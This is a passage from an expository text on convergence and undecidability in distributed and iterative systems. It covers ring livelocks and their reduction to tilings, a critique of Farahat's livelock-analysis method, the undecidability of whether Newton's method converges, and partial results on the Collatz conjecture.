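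*Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2025) goes further by giving a new proof instead of checking an old one. The algorithm builds a tree that connects every machine to a chosen root by a shortest path. The new proof, fully verified in Coq, covers an unfair daemon and variables with no upper limit. It is constructive, meaning it builds the falling quantity explicitly, whereas a proof by contradiction could rule out an endless run without showing how long recovery takes. The algorithm can take exponentially many moves, and the new quantity may help find a tighter bound.

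### Rings of every size

Testing small rings can be misleading. Suppose each machine holds 0 or 1 and copies its left neighbour whenever they differ, and the legitimate states are those in which all the machines agree. With two machines, the first move always produces agreement. With three, the daemon can start from (0, 0, 1) and pick machines 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1:

(1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1)

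The ring has returned to its starting state without its machines ever agreeing, so it can repeat the same steps forever. This is called a livelock. Checking a rule on rings of up to six machines can't exclude a livelock that appears only in larger rings.

No program can decide for every rule whether a livelock exists at some ring size. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) attributes this result to Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir. It holds even for rings in which each machine reads only its left neighbour and, after moving, can't move again until that neighbour has changed. Searching larger and larger rings will eventually find a livelock if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no other method can confirm the absence of a livelock for every such rule.

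The proof turns livelocks into tilings. Each machine's moves form a row of square tiles, and each tile records the number the machine read, its old number and its new one. Neighbouring tiles in a row must match because the new number after one move is the old number before the next. Tiles in neighbouring rows must match because each machine reads what its left neighbour wrote. Each row repeats because the run is endless, and the last row joins the first because the machines form a ring. A livelock is therefore a rectangular pattern of tiles whose opposite edges match. Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide, for every set of tiles, whether such a pattern exists.

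Farahat proposes a method that still settles many individual cases. It pairs each possible move with the neighbour's move that enables it, and repeatedly discards pairs that can't be part of any endless pattern. If no pairs are left, no ring of any size has a livelock. Otherwise the method tries to build a livelock from the remaining pairs, and if it fails, the result is inconclusive. In 55 of 2,215 tests, a simpler method that looked for each enabling move separately reported livelocks that didn't exist.

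Farahat tested the method on 4,349 rules and found no errors, but he checked its answers by exhaustive search only for rings of up to six machines. He describes the method as conclusive in every test, but it returned "inconclusive" for a rule derived from Jarkko Kari's set of 14 tiles, which can cover the plane but only without repeating. He also calls the first stage a complete test for the absence of livelocks, but the undecidability result rules out such a test. Because the method doesn't take into account which states are legitimate, it reports a livelock in Dijkstra's ring, where a single privilege is supposed to circulate forever.

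Designing a rule can be easier than checking one. Farahat reports that Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir also showed that the design problem for self-stabilizing rings of this kind is decidable. The two results are compatible, because a designer needs only one rule that works and can avoid those that are hard to check.

### Newton's method with exact numbers

On a real computer, a program can always determine whether Newton's method converges from a given start, because there are finitely many floating-point numbers and the run must eventually repeat one. In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale studied an idealized computer that stores and calculates with real numbers exactly and can test whether one is larger than another. They showed that, in general, even this machine can't decide whether Newton's method will converge.

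A polynomial with four or more different roots, all of them real, such as (x² − 1)(x² − 4), shows why. In the 1950s the Hungarian mathematician Béla Barna proved that Newton's method fails for such a polynomial from so many real starting points that even an infinite list couldn't contain them all, but that these points don't fill any interval.

Suppose a machine could answer "fails" for every failing start after finitely many operations and comparisons. The starts that follow one particular sequence of comparisons are those that satisfy finitely many polynomial inequalities, so they form finitely many intervals and single points. All the possible finite sequences of comparisons can be listed, so all the intervals and points on which the machine answers "fails" can be listed too. By Barna's theorem, none of these can be an interval. The list therefore contains only single points, and it can't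 include every failing start because there are uncountably many.

Convergence is easier to confirm than failure, because a program can apply Smale's alpha test after each step of Newton's method. From any start that leads to one of the four roots, the estimate eventually passes the test, which proves convergence, but from a failing start the program never stops. For rings, by contrast, a search can confirm a livelock but can't always confirm its absence. The failing starts for this polynomial have total length zero, so a start picked at random has probability zero of failing. The theorem rules out a method that is right for every start, but such a method would have little practical advantage over one that is right for almost all of them.

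### The Collatz rule

The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches this cycle.

The runs are irregular. The number 26 reaches 1 after 10 steps and 28 after 18, but 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. In a project published in 2025, David Barina checked by computer that every start up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹, reaches 1. So a register running this rule returns to the cycle 4, 2, 1 after being overwritten with any positive whole number up to that limit. Nobody has proved that the basin contains every positive whole number.

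There is good reason to expect every starting number to reach 1. When n is odd, 3n + 1 is even, so at least one halving follows. If the later numbers were odd or even at random, two halvings would follow on average, and each odd number would typically lead to an odd number about three-quarters as large. The logarithm of n would then fall on average, like the quantities in Herman's ring. But the starting number determines every step here, while the machines in Herman's ring toss coins, so an average fall doesn't rule out a particular number that keeps rising, or a second cycle far beyond 2⁷¹.

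The rule has more than one cycle on the negative numbers. Starting from −1, it gives −2 and then returns to −1. Starting from −5, it gives −14, −7, −20 and −10, then returns to −5. The argument about averages also applies to negative numbers, so a proof has to use something that distinguishes positive numbers from negative ones.

Mathematicians have proved weaker statements. In 1976 Riho Terras showed that almost every start eventually leads to a number smaller than itself. In 2003 Ilia Krasikov and Jeffrey Lagarias showed that, for large x, at least x^0.84 of the numbers up to x reach 1. In 2019 Terence Tao went further than Terras. He proved that for any function f(n) that grows without limit, even one as slow as log log log n, almost every start n eventually leads to a number below f(n). Here "almost every" means that the share of exceptions tends to zero when each number n is weighted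 by 1/n. There could still be infinitely many exceptions, and because f(n) grows without limit, the theorem doesn't show that the other starts reach 1.

In 1972 John Conway proved that no program can decide, for every rule in a wider class and every starting number, whether the run reaches 1. These rules multiply n by a fraction that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number. The Collatz conjecture may still be provable, but it can't be settled by a general method for rules of this type, because none exists.

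If the Collatz conjecture is true, the number of steps left to reach 1 is a variant function for the Collatz rule. Anyone can calculate its value for a given start by running the rule and counting the steps. Proving that the count is finite for every start is the same as proving the conjecture.
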